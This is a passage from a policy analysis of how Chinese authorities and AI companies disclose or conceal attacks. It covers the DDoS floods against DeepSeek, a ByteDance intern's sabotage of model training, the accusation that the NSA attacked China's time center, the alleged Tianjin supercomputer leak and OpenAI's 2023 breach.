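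Even an attack that came only from American addresses wouldn't reveal who ordered it. In some of the floods, the attackers sent requests to unrelated servers with DeepSeek's address forged as the sender, so DeepSeek received the replies from bystanders' addresses. Other attackers use botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices such as home routers and video recorders. By October 2025, the world's largest botnet drew most of its power from devices on American internet providers, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *DDoS-for-Hire*.

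Two botnets joined the attack on DeepSeek early on January 30. XLab told reporters that both were for hire and that somebody had evidently paid to use them, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). In August 2025, US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old from Oregon with running one of the two, RapperBot, for paying customers. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, announced the charge in *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*.

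If the charge is true, Chinese state media were partly right, but that doesn't help their case against Washington. RapperBot's targets included addresses belonging to the US Defense Department, and its best customers were extortionists who often attacked Chinese gambling sites, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported from the criminal complaint. XLab itself linked RapperBot to a March attack on Elon Musk's platform X. The defendant admitted wiping the logs about once a week, and the surviving data start in April, so investigators will probably never learn from RapperBot's records who hired it to attack DeepSeek in January.

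The Chinese government has itself argued that IP addresses can mislead about who is behind an attack. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, August 2025) endorsed a Chinese report that the US government had attacked China through Germany, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands. Three of those countries were also on XLab's list of sources in January. By this logic, the US government could have been behind the traffic from Singapore, and anyone could have been behind the traffic from the United States.

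### Too many users

DeepSeek might have struggled that week even without an attack. Its chatbot had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store within days, and the small company was facing the kind of demand that OpenAI had spent two years preparing for. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) gave both causes in its headline.

The best evidence that user growth and attacks together caused the disruption comes from Xiao Xinguang, chairman of the Chinese security firm Antiy. Guo and Ma interviewed him for *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访* in the Chinese edition of Global Times. Xiao believed that the attacks were political, so he had no obvious reason to play them down. But he said that exponential growth in users had kept DeepSeek's systems under constant heavy load, and that DDoS attacks on top of this load caused the delays and crashes.

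The timing fits his account. The waves that NSFOCUS detected lasted 35 minutes on average against DeepSeek's developer interface and a little over an hour against the chatbot. But TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* reports that the disruption lasted several days. NSFOCUS may have missed much of the attack, since it didn't list the requests imitating real users, which XLab considered the most effective. But those requests are also the hardest for an outsider to tell apart from real newcomers. XLab put the peak at 03:00 to 04:00 in Beijing on January 28 and took the hour as a sign of a cross-border attack. It was early afternoon in New York, when many curious Americans were awake and had just read about DeepSeek in the news.

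However, some of the traffic can't have come from people signing up for the chatbot. NSFOCUS, XLab and a third Chinese firm, 360, all reported floods with forged sender addresses, which sign-ups don't generate. All three firms sell security products, so they had a commercial interest in a dramatic story, but they would have had to invent quite similar data. It seems safe to conclude that the attacks were real and that nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much of the trouble they caused.

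DeepSeek had little reason to lie about the attacks, because there is little shame in being too popular. But it may still have preferred to talk about attackers, because admitting that it had run short of computing power would have drawn attention to American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

### What Beijing had riding on DeepSeek

DeepSeek gained most of its official prestige after the attacks. On February 3 a national supercomputing platform began offering its models. On February 17 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting Xi Jinping held with leading entrepreneurs. On March 4 the spokesman for China's legislature said DeepSeek was contributing "Chinese wisdom" to the world, as quoted in Global Times' *Rise of DeepSeek, other companies demonstrates innovation and inclusivity* (2025). Two weeks later the foreign ministry opposed an American ban on using DeepSeek on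 government devices, according to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek* (2025).

Lower-level officials hurried to join in. In its magazine that February, QiAnXin (2025) described government departments and state companies rushing to install large models, and said that doing so had become a measure of how well they were carrying out the national "AI+" campaign. QiAnXin's researchers had publicized the attacks on DeepSeek, but the company was also one of DeepSeek's sharper critics. The magazine found that 88.9 percent of privately installed models were open to anyone on the internet without a password, and it argued that DeepSeek had sacrificed security to keep its costs low.

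Chinese leaders then wrote this enthusiasm into planning documents. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal under "AI+" for adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In October the Communist Party's leadership published its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications.

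These goals are mostly about using AI, so a lab could lose a training run without causing any ministry to miss its adoption target, and the loss would be easy to hide. But once thousands of offices depend on a company's products, admitting that someone had tampered with the training of its models would make those offices doubt the software they had installed.

### When an attack flatters the victim

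The experts Global Times interviewed described the January attacks almost as an honor. Xiao compared DeepSeek to *Black Myth: Wukong*, a hit Chinese video game that was also attacked after its release. He said that both had withstood the attacks and that China's information technology kept creating new legends. An attack suggests that its target is successful, and DeepSeek's problems began the same week American investors panicked about it. XLab's experts worried that such attacks could damage China's "technological image", but these only slowed DeepSeek's sign-up page.

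The effect on disclosure can be large. Under the decision rule above and its made-up values, the victim loses 4 in prestige and should disclose if the chance of exposure is above 60 percent. If the attack instead raises the victim's prestige by 1, the threshold falls to 20 percent. If the victim also names nobody, and so reduces retaliation pressure from 3 to 1, it does better by disclosing even with no chance of exposure.

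A ruined training run would look very different, because the attacker would have to get inside the company or recruit somebody who was already there. The company would have failed to notice until it had wasted weeks of work on scarce chips, and it would have no successful product to point to. The admission would be painful for DeepSeek in particular, which is famous for doing more with fewer resources and would have to concede that it had also skimped on security.

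But admitting sabotage could help China's prestige if everyone already knew that a Chinese model was six months late and foreign analysts were blaming Chinese chips. Sabotage would then be the more flattering explanation, because it would imply that the Americans were frightened enough to cheat. After the panic of January 2025, many people in China would find that easy to believe. The accusation would also work better once the lab had trained a replacement, because officials could then say that the lab had withstood the attack. So if Beijing ever announces the sabotage of a training run, it may well do so late, alongside a successful new model. If outsiders haven't noticed a delay, though, it is hard to see what prestige Beijing would gain by revealing one.

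### What the case predicts

The case suggests that when a public service is attacked, the company quickly says so, state media point to the United States, and the foreign ministry avoids committing itself. This gives Beijing an accusation that it can drop without consequence, and it fits Weiss and Dafoe's finding that Chinese citizens approve of bluster. The ministry's part is the least certain, because the worst attacks came during a public holiday.

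The case is a poor guide to how China would handle sabotage of a model still in development. The attackers interrupted access to R1, but no one has shown that they affected the model itself. DeepSeek had already released R1 for anyone to download, and Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were soon offering it on their own cloud services. DeepSeek also couldn't have hidden the outage from people trying to sign up.

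A training run serves no customers, so the first three weeks of January may be a better precedent for sabotage of one than the notice of January 28. According to XLab, the attacks had already begun in those weeks, but few people outside the company noticed anything wrong, and DeepSeek apparently said nothing.

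## ByteDance's sabotaged training runs in 2024

The clearest case of deliberate interference with model training at a major Chinese developer involved an intern rather than a foreign power. ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok, also makes Doubao, which was China's most-used chatbot in 2024. In August of that year, it dismissed Tian Keyu, a Peking University student who had interned for three years on its advertising technology team. ByteDance made no public announcement at the time, but later said it had informed two business associations that fight corporate fraud and Tian's university, which it expected to discipline him.

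The sabotage stayed secret for about two months. On Friday, October 18, a report about it spread on the messaging app WeChat, according to TechNode (2024). Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that an anonymous page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, included a recording in which the intern supposedly confessed, and that a second page appeared the same day claiming the recording was fake. On Saturday ByteDance published a statement on Toutiao, its news app, confirming that an intern, whom it didn't name, had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a model. It said that the reports of the damage were exaggerated and that its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected.

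### The lawsuit and the denials

ByteDance might have left the matter there if Tian had accepted the blame. Company insiders told the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that he kept denying the sabotage and accused another intern, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. On November 5 ByteDance sent its staff a notice that dated the attacks to June and July and said that Tian had been unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance then sued him, and a Beijing court accepted the case on November 25, according to Xu (2024) in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. The company wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Lawsuits between companies and employees are common in China, but Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it was unusual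 to sue an intern, and for so much.

The suit soon became awkward. Tian was the first author of an image-generation paper from ByteDance and Peking University that won a major AI award in December, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024).

The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract, but rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to the news site 凤凰网 in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian also forfeited his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026, according to the technology outlet Zimubang in *田柯宇“投毒”疑云*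 (2026).

Tian, by then running a startup that investors had valued at $200 million, gave his side on a podcast on October 12. He admitted stopping another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He said he had never been short of computing power, and that he acted because this intern was shutting down other people's work and the team's leader hadn't dealt with it. He told Bloomberg it was a "vigilante act". He also denied ever blaming anyone else, which contradicts what the ByteDance insiders said in 2024.

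Within a day, a statement of more than 10,000 characters disputing most of this appeared online. Five people who had worked with him or knew of the events signed it.

### How much damage?

The sabotage now has four versions, and they agree on little except that Tian interfered with somebody's training.

| | Rumors, October 2024 | ByteDance | Former colleagues, 2026 | Tian, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
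| Duration | About two months | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About ten days |
| Target | A cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs | One team's research project | Two projects, one small and one large | One intern's programs |
| Loss | Tens of millions of dollars | Far less than rumored; later claimed 8 million yuan | Months of work by a large team | Some harm to one intern's experiments |

The Chinese phrase for the rumored loss meant ten million dollars or more, which some English reports translated as "millions" and others as "tens of millions". The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, stated a loss of $10 million as fact, although the article called it an allegation.

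The rumored figures and ByteDance's are far apart. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU per hour, running 8,000 GPUs for two months would cost about $23 million, so the rumor implies that the sabotage wasted a large share of the cluster's work. The $1.1 million that ByteDance claimed would pay for about 375 GPUs over the same two months, or for all 8,000 for about three days.

ByteDance's claim isn't a reliable measure of the damage either, because the company wanted to play down the damage to its customers while convincing the judge it was large. ByteDance doesn't seem to have published the number of GPUs affected. The court based its award on Tian's contract, so the award doesn't show how large the damage was.

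ByteDance's assurance that only a research project had suffered may be true but incomplete. The colleagues say that the main target from the spring onward was Goku, a video-generation project that ByteDance started in April 2024, two months after OpenAI unveiled its video model Sora. Managers gave Goku a growing share of the company's GPUs and brought in specialist engineers to keep its training stable. A project can be important to a company's strategy long before it becomes a product, and a foreign saboteur would probably prefer to attack it at that stage.

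凤凰网 looked up three signatories of the colleagues' statement and found that two were joint first authors on Goku. The statement therefore probably comes from people who were there, but they have an obvious grievance, and no outsider appears to have checked the internal records they rely on. ByteDance didn't respond to the new allegations. The start date, the number of GPUs and the amount of lost work remain unverified.

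### Months of looking for a bug

If accurate, the colleagues' account of how they found the sabotage is the part of the case most useful for forecasting. They say that for months they didn't know there was any sabotage to report.

They trace the first interference to March, on a small project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. One of its models wouldn't train properly. The fault disappeared after a colleague replaced one component, and nobody found the cause. Later, Goku's training runs began to fail every day or two, and eventually they could hardly run for two or three hours without failing. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the system around the clock, with handover meetings every morning and evening. According to the statement, Tian attended troubleshooting meetings and read the group chat, so he knew that his colleagues didn't suspect a person. *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”*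 (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu that is very hostile to Tian, adds that the repeated failures made some of them doubt their own technical judgment.

They understandably blamed the machines. The same commentary cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, without sabotage. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a similar run on 1,000 would be interrupted about once every two days. Goku seems to have started with roughly that many, so when its runs first began failing every day or two, the failure rate was close to what ordinary faults would have produced.

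The comparison is crude because different clusters and software fail at different rates. It also doesn't cover the later stage, when Goku's runs were failing every few hours. By then the team knew something was badly wrong, but a new project on new infrastructure can have many serious bugs. Each time a run recovered after a change, the engineers had to wonder whether they had fixed the problem or it had just stopped for a while.

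The team found the answer partly by luck. On July 30, someone investigating a failed run noticed odd code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian told the team's leader that he had wanted to study the code, and the team dropped the matter because it had no further evidence. The next day, another colleague found suspicious files in Tian's personal folder.

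A professional saboteur would presumably not have left those files behind. Without them, ByteDance might have kept believing it had a persistent technical fault, and if asked about Goku's delay, it would have sincerely blamed an accident. The lack of confirmed state sabotage of AI training is therefore even weaker evidence that no state has tried it.

The case also suggests that a victim can sincerely understate the damage. ByteDance dated the attacks to June and July, while the colleagues date them back to March. If the colleagues are right, the company may have left out the earlier attacks because it couldn't prove them, or it may not have known about them. Engineers who have spent months fixing and restarting a system will struggle to say afterward which of its failures were sabotage.

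### How the story got out

ByteDance had little to gain by announcing the sabotage in August. No customer had noticed anything. The company faced no pressure to retaliate, because it could dismiss the culprit, but it would have got no sympathy for being the victim of its own intern. If retaliation pressure and sympathy are both set to zero and the other made-up values are unchanged, then under the decision rule used earlier, disclosure is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 71 percent. A company can therefore have reason to keep quiet even if it doesn't fear escalation. This isn't peculiar to Chinese companies, since OpenAI also said nothing publicly about a breach in 2023 until reporters learned of it.

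ByteDance probably underestimated the chance of exposure. The anonymous posts of October 18 claimed that the attacks had harmed the work of nearly 30 employees, any of whom could have talked. The posts also complained that Tian had escaped punishment and was using social media to repair his reputation. The company's silence had let him give his own account, which seems to have made the people who had lost months of work angry enough to give theirs. A victim that hides sabotage has to consider how its staff will feel about the secrecy, particularly if they think the culprit is going unpunished.

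The posts also spread on platforms that ByteDance didn't control, including WeChat, which belongs to its competitor Tencent, and GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft. The Chinese government could have ordered Chinese platforms to delete the story, but it had no obvious reason to protect a private company from embarrassment over an intern. The state-owned Legal Weekly and the news site of China's top prosecutors' office later reported the lawsuit, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

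About a day after the story came out, ByteDance confirmed the sabotage but denied the rumored scale. This was easier because the figure in the rumors was apparently much too high. ByteDance could call it "seriously exaggerated" without giving its own figure, and its admission read partly as a correction of other people's mistakes. If the posts had given an accurate figure, the company would have had to confirm it, dispute it dishonestly or refuse to comment.

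### If the suspect had worked for a foreign service

Nothing suggests that Tian worked for anyone else. If the evidence had pointed to a foreign intelligence service, the story would have been much less likely to come out. This is an inference that the ByteDance case did not test. State security officers would probably have taken over the investigation. An employee who posted about it could have been prosecuted under state-secrets law, whereas the colleagues who signed the statement in 2026 mainly risked a defamation dispute. Censors would have had a reason to remove the posts. The company would have been unlikely to sue in open court, so reporters would have had no case or ruling to cover.

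An order to keep the sabotage secret might still have come too late. According to the colleagues, everyone who had been troubleshooting spent July 31 comparing Tian's files with the failures of the previous months, and the company's security staff questioned him only afterward. In a similar case involving a spy, dozens of engineers could know about the sabotage before any official told them it was secret. Some of ByteDance's engineers were in Seattle, where Chinese police couldn't easily stop them from talking to a reporter. Beijing would have a better chance of keeping sabotage secret at a state laboratory, or at a company whose engineers all work in China.

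ByteDance's October 2024 statement said that an intern had interfered with training, that the company had dismissed him and that the damage was smaller than people thought. All of this could also have been true if a foreign government had recruited the intern. If rumors of foreign sabotage leak from a Chinese lab, the easiest response may be to confirm that an employee did it and omit that the employee was working for a foreign government.

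## How Beijing treated attacks on two state research centers

In two more recent cases the victim was a Chinese state institute, so the government itself had to decide what to say. In October 2025 it publicly accused the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, of attacking the institute that keeps China's official time. But in February 2026 an anonymous seller offered what was supposedly 10 petabytes of data from a state supercomputing center, and no Chinese authority appears to have commented in the ten months since.

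China accused the NSA of spying on the time institute and preparing to disrupt it, and the supercomputing center suffered a theft, if the seller told the truth. Neither case was sabotage in the strict sense. But the state owned both centers, unlike DeepSeek or ByteDance, and Beijing could control almost everything Chinese people heard about them.

### The attack on Beijing Time

The National Time Service Center in Xi'an generates Beijing Time, which the whole country uses, and supplies it to telecom networks, banks, the power grid and the armed forces. On October 19, 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, announced on WeChat that the NSA had been attacking the center since 2022. Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, repeated the ministry's list of what such an attack could cause, including power outages, paralyzed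 transport and failed space launches. The ministry described these only as possible effects and didn't report that any clock had been wrong.

The ministry said it had evidence but left it out of the post, according to Fortune's *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025). CNCERT, the national computer emergency center, supplied some in a separate report, which said the hackers first broke into the phones of more than ten employees. In September 2022 they used a network administrator's phone to get the login details for an office computer. They logged in to that computer more than 80 times between April and August 2023, then installed their own software on the network. At first they had to switch off the antivirus program remotely each time they used the software. By the summer of 2024 they were copying data from a server that checks users' identities.

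CNCERT blamed the NSA mainly because one tool used in the attack closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking system, and another hid in the same part of Windows as older tools linked to the agency. CNCERT also published the addresses of some of the servers that controlled the attack. This is more evidence than Chinese state media offered when they blamed the United States for the attacks on DeepSeek, but it isn't conclusive. A group called the Shadow Brokers put DanderSpritz online in 2017, so other hackers have had years to study and copy it. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* noted that neither China's allies nor private security companies had backed the accusation.

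The evidence is weakest for the ministry's most alarming claim, that the NSA tried to get into a ground-based timing system that backs up China's satellite navigation so that it could "disable and sabotage" the system. CNCERT sorted the main tools into three types, for maintaining access, building hidden connections and stealing data. None of these types is meant for sabotage. The attackers may have planned to add a sabotage tool later, but the activity CNCERT documented in detail was espionage.

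Beijing therefore made two of the four statements a victim can make, that the attack was deliberate and that the NSA did it. It admitted that data had been stolen but denied any disruption. Pretoria News (2025) reported China's claim that its security services had "blocked and neutralised" the operation. That claim is generous, since by CNCERT's own account the intruders had free access to an office computer for more than a year. Because the clocks kept working, the ministry could still present the case as a success for Chinese investigators.

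#### What the Americans said

An NSA official told The Record that the agency neither confirms nor denies media allegations about its operations. The US Embassy in Beijing didn't address the accusation but described Chinese hacking as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the US government and American companies. The Hacker News (2026) reported that President Trump acknowledged in May 2026 that the United States had carried out cyberattacks on China, but he didn't elaborate, so his remark doesn't confirm this attack.

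The NSA's policy makes an accusation safer for Beijing. If the ministry exaggerated the plan to disrupt the clocks, the NSA won't correct the claim, because it would have to explain what it was really doing there.

The foreign ministry was still using the case ten months later. On August 27, 2026, when a reporter asked its spokesman, Lin Jian, about the American seizure of internet domains that Washington linked to Chinese state hackers, Lin cited the time center as proof that the United States prepares attacks on China's critical infrastructure, and complained that Washington had never responded. Global Times published two English versions of his remarks. *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) quotes him accusing the United States of preparing for "large-scale sabotage", while *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) translates the phrase as "large-scale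 destructive operations". The Chinese word that Legal Daily printed, *pohuai*, can mean either sabotage or destruction. Nothing seems to have been damaged in this case, so anyone counting Chinese accusations of American sabotage needs to check each one for actual damage.

### Ten petabytes from Tianjin

The National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China's first, opened in 2009. It runs large calculations for more than 6,000 clients, including defense researchers, and sells computing for AI. On February 4, 2026, a user of a criminal forum offered more than 10 petabytes of the center's data for sale, about what 10,000 good laptops can hold. Two days later, an account called FlamingChina posted samples on the messaging service Telegram.

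Several outsiders examined the samples and thought they were real. *China's massive data leak of military secrets ?*, a post on the security researcher Marc Hofer's blog NetAskari, described screenshots of internal directories, user credentials and a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting bomb. The report included models of an aircraft carrier and of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher that Taiwan had recently bought. SpyCloud reported in its *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) that it had found a manual for the center's computing system and a folder of stealth aircraft work containing pirated engineering software. In *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, Yee reported that Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN the files were what he would expect from the center.

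None of them could confirm the size of the theft. The samples came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of what the seller claimed to have. A person who said they were the hacker told Hofer that they had entered through a compromised remote-access system and spread the copying across many machines for about six months. CNN couldn't verify this. Copying 10 petabytes in six months would require an average of about 5 gigabits per second. A supercomputing center could have that much capacity, and its clients regularly move large files, but somebody should have noticed the copying. NetAskari suspected help from an insider.

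PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) reported that another sceptic, Vx-underground, which archives malicious software, had never heard of FlamingChina and estimated that storing so much data would cost about $43,000 a month. The price also looked suspiciously low for a country's weapons research. SpyCloud put the original asking price at 10 Monero, a cryptocurrency, and converted this to about $320. However, one Monero had cost more than $100 for years, so SpyCloud probably misplaced a decimal point. A price of about $3,000 would match the fee that NetAskari says the seller charged just to see the list of files. CNN later heard that the full set was priced at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

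In late March, Hofer published an update after more contact with the supposed hacker. Risky Bulletin (2026) said this made the breach look "more real by the day", but quoted Hofer's warning that it still wasn't irrefutable proof. The most likely explanation may be that someone hacked the center and then exaggerated how much they took.

CNN asked China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, to comment on the alleged breach of the National Supercomputing Center. They had not commented by April 9, according to *The alleged breach of China’s National Supercomputing Center* (Paganini, 2026). The aviation site Fliegerfaust checked the center's notices page the next day and found nothing about a breach, but this is less significant because the newest notice was from June 2023.

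No Chinese body seems to have confirmed or denied the theft between then and early December. Lin could easily have mentioned it when he listed China's grievances in August, but he cited the time center instead. The security company 360 told Feng about foreign attacks on Chinese energy, telecoms, transport and timekeeping during 2025, but apparently left out supercomputing.

### How an attack stays out of the news

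If the Tianjin center discovered that someone had been copying its files for months, it would have to tell the government quickly. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since November 1, 2025, give an operator of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident to its supervising department and the police. If the incident is especially grave, the department then has half an hour to tell the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security. Most other operators have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator. They must also send a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

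All these reports go to officials, and the measures don't require anyone to inform the public. China's Personal Information Protection Law can require an organization to tell people that their personal data has leaked, but bomb simulations aren't personal data. The Cybersecurity Law, whose amended text took effect on January 1, 2026, requires anyone who publishes information about network attacks to follow state rules. A victim therefore has a legal reason to ask officials before going public.

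For comparison, *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026) reported in November on a suspected breach of Fugaku, which the Japanese research institute Riken operates. The public learned that an investigation was under way and that the intruders might have taken data on more than 4,000 users. Nobody outside the Chinese government has a comparable official figure for Tianjin.

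The engineer would also have to consider the Law on Guarding State Secrets, whose latest revision took effect on May 1, 2024. It classifies secrets in defense, science and technology, and other fields at three levels. The bomb report in the Tianjin samples was marked at the lowest level, for ten years. An employee who told a reporter that the report was genuine could be confirming a state secret, even though anyone on Telegram could already read it.

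The revision also added a category of "work secrets", matters that aren't state secrets but could have some adverse effect if leaked. The category could cover almost any embarrassing incident at a state body. Internet companies that find leaked state secrets on their services must stop them from spreading, keep records and report them.

Beijing censors news that still gets out. The Communist Party's propaganda department has directly overseen the press since 2018. The Cyberspace Administration, which is also the office of a party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, orders platforms to remove posts. Under 2017 rules, websites need its license to publish news, and only established news organizations and companies they control can get one for original reporting. Foreign coverage is hard to reach because the Great Firewall, China's system of internet filters, blocks Telegram and CNN. DomainTools'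 *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* describes the system as a joint effort by state-run internet providers, equipment makers and university laboratories.

The Cyberspace Administration, which CNN asked about Tianjin, thus receives reports of serious breaches and also decides whether people may discuss them online.

An earlier leak gives some idea of how China handles such news. In 2022 a seller offered a database with information on up to a billion Chinese citizens, which the seller said came from the Shanghai police. Yee recalls that it had been openly accessible on the internet for more than a year. The social media site Weibo soon blocked the hashtag "data leak", and Shanghai's authorities didn't publicly confirm the loss. Nobody seems to have published a censorship order about Tianjin, so it is unclear whether officials suppressed that story or just ignored it.

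The system is much weaker abroad, where the Tianjin samples remained available. ByteDance's secret also got out, although the government had less reason to protect that one. The same laws applied to the time center, which serves the armed forces and must have many secrets, yet the ministry described how hackers had moved through the center's network. The rules that let Beijing keep quiet therefore don't explain when it chooses to.

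### Why one attack and not the other?

Beijing's earlier accusations help in judging the possible explanations. In June 2022, authorities in Xi'an said they were investigating an attack by overseas hackers on Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and military research. That September, a government virus center blamed the NSA. At the time, China rarely disclosed specific attacks, according to HKFP, a Hong Kong news site. It has done so more often since. In April 2025, for example, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks during the Asian Winter Games, according to Chen, Master and Lee in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*.

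| | Polytechnical University | Time center | Tianjin center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke first | Chinese authorities, June 2022 | Chinese authorities, October 2025 | Anonymous seller, February 2026 |
| Attacker | Unnamed for three months, then the NSA | NSA | Unknown |
| Loss | Over 140 gigabytes, including data from other Chinese targets | Stolen data, but no disruption | Up to 10 petabytes, unconfirmed |
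| Official reaction | Accusation | Accusation | None known |

**A government loses little by announcing a foiled attack.** Under the earlier decision rule, with its made-up values, a victim that loses no prestige should disclose if the chance of exposure is above 33 percent, down from 60 percent. If more than a year has passed and retaliation pressure has also dropped from 3 to 1, disclosure is better at any chance of exposure above zero. That fits the time center case well. But the university case shows that Beijing will sometimes admit a successful theft. The amount it admitted was about 70,000 times smaller than the Tianjin claim, so perhaps Beijing admits small losses but hides enormous ones.

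**Beijing may want a culprit before it admits an attack.** Accusing the NSA supports China's argument that the United States is the world's worst hacker. Admitting that an unknown hacker called FlamingChina robbed a state computing center used by defense researchers wouldn't help that argument, and it would look even worse if an insider had helped. However, Chinese authorities announced the university attack three months before they named anyone. They may have suspected the NSA from the beginning, in which case the delay is weak evidence of how they treat attackers they can't identify.

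**The ministry chose when to publicize the time center case.** The last event CNCERT dated was in July 2024, so the government waited about 15 months. When it spoke, more than a dozen countries had recently accused three Chinese companies of helping with cyber-espionage, and Trump and Xi were about to meet in South Korea. In the Tianjin case, the seller of the files chose the date, and officials who replied would have faced questions about material that foreign analysts were already reading.

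Confirming the theft would also have helped the seller, because buyers didn't know whether the 10 petabytes of data existed. Hofer thought that only foreign intelligence services could use so much data, so the most likely buyers were the ones Beijing would least want to help. Cary suspected that some foreign governments already had the data, which would make confirmation less harmful. A false denial was also risky, because the seller could have responded with more samples.

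The Tianjin case was more embarrassing than the one at the time center. If the claim is true, a center full of weapons research failed to notice about half a year of continuous copying, and all its clients now have to ask what they lost. The time center's failures were also bad, but the Ministry of State Security could say that its own officers caught the Americans. It is hard to see which agency could take credit in Tianjin. The ministry has an obvious interest in publicizing its successes, and less in announcing that a site it helps protect had its data stolen.

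The two cases differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The comparison also only works if there was a large theft in Tianjin for Beijing to hide. If the seller invented most of it, officials may just have decided not to answer a criminal, as many governments would.

The authorities may also still break their silence about Tianjin. If they take as long as they did over the time center, they would make an announcement around May 2027. They might well make one if investigators trace the theft to the United States, and it would probably emphasize the tracing more than the amount of data stolen.

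### Naming American models without alleging an attack

In a September 2026 article in the Cyberspace Administration's journal, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six major risks from AI, beginning with threats to the party's political control. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and warned that some countries could now find and exploit weaknesses fast enough to endanger Chinese infrastructure. But he didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

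The article suggests that Beijing can get some of the mobilization benefit without saying it was successfully attacked. In it, Chen used the threat to argue for stronger defenses and criticized American export controls and closed models, but he didn't have to admit that any Chinese system had failed.

State media have come a little closer to alleging attacks on Chinese AI developers. An unnamed expert told Feng that an American hacking group called NightEagle had been active since 2023 and was targeting companies and institutions that work on AI and large language models, among other technologies. The expert said the group had stolen emails from one organization for nearly a year, but didn't name the organization or describe any damage.

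## OpenAI's undisclosed breach of 2023 and the reporting laws passed since

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. That April, executives told the staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in San Francisco. They also told the board, but not the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

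The breach stayed secret until July 4, 2024, when The New York Times reported it in a story that also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Two anonymous people who knew about the breach told the Times that executives had kept it from the public because the hacker took no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no danger to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual with "no known ties" to another country's government.

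The second reason is somewhat circular. OpenAI didn't call the FBI because it thought no foreign government was involved, but the FBI was much better placed to check that. The company may well have been right about the hacker, but "no known ties" is weak evidence if nobody with access to intelligence files has looked for any.

The first reason matters more for sabotage. It implies that a company owes disclosure to outsiders whose data it has lost. By that standard, a lab would almost never announce a ruined training run, because the lab itself suffers the loss.

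Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a program manager who worked on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information and that its real motive was political. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that the alleged leaks were to journalists. Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the Times reported it in full.

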